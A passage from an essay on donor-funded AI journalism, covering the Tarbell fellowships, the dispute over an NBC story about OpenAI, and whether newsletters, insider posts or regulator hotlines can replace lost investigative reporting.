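Donors now fund some of the reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to work for several months at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave $487,000 to a project called "Unmasking AI", as it announced in *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026).

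Few reporters specialise in frontier AI companies, so sixteen fellows could noticeably increase coverage of them, even though the fellowships replace only a tiny fraction of the thousands of jobs cut. The fellows also work at established outlets, which insiders are more likely to trust than a new website. The main weakness of the fellowships is that they last only months, while winning a source's confidence can take years.

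The NBC story about OpenAI's legal threats led to a dispute over this kind of funding. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the groups it described, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that fellows and newsrooms have "total autonomy" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

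OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, since readers should know when an organisation in a story helps pay the reporter. But according to Tani, the company objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. Its complaint is no reason to think the story was wrong.

Donors may also influence which subjects reporters cover, even if they never see a draft. Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that worries about the risks of advanced AI and has ties to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent topics in 2025, but most reporters assigned to AI would probably cover them. Favouritism towards Anthropic would be more worrying. Tani writes that fellows have produced scoops critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some evidence against it.

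The Future of Life Institute says it has no editorial control over "Unmasking AI", but its summary of the project lists "influencing policy and regulatory changes in AI" among the goals. A company that dislikes one of the stories will probably quote that line, even if every fact in the story is correct. Donor funding is also fragile, because a few foundations with similar views supply much of it and could lose interest together.

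### What could replace lost reporting

Matherly and Greenwood tracked 352 online news sites and found no sign that they made up for lost newspapers. Jiang and Kong found the same for online media in a study of toxic emissions. Corruption charges were about 5% lower after a nonprofit newsroom opened. A drop that size would offset much of the harm from losing a newspaper, but the estimate is so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance, so it's unclear whether nonprofit newsrooms help.

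Unlike most local news sites, specialist newsletters and blogs may have writers who understand AI better than newspaper reporters do. Redwood Research, for instance, could explain why Anthropic's training errors mattered, but it was mainly analysing what Anthropic had already disclosed. A newsletter can compare public documents as well as a newspaper can, but it seldom has the lawyers to defend a story based on a leak or the staff to spend months confirming one.

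An insider can also post directly online. Kokotajlo did so on LessWrong, but the public saw OpenAI's exit agreements only after Vox obtained them. No editor had checked whether the person who wrote the GitHub post about Huawei worked there. Posting anonymously can also be riskier than giving an interview, because no reporter removes details that only a few people could know.

Local companies increased their voluntary disclosures by about a quarter after a newspaper closed, according to research by White and Kim described in W. P. Carey Magazine. These disclosures included press releases and performance forecasts, so investors may have learned more about expected sales but nothing about violations.

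Regulators' hotlines are the most promising substitute for the press when the evidence comes from insiders. The law protects many employees who use them but few who call a reporter, and officials can demand documents to test a claim. In the model, a good hotline lowers r because fewer employees need the press. If r fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the bottom row of the table, a 30% cut would leave detection at 30% instead of 28%, recovering about a third of the loss.

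That calculation assumes that the agency eventually makes the case public, but the agency may keep the report confidential, settle quietly or decide that the conduct was legal. An employee who then went public, as European law sometimes allows, would still need a news outlet with enough staff to check her story.
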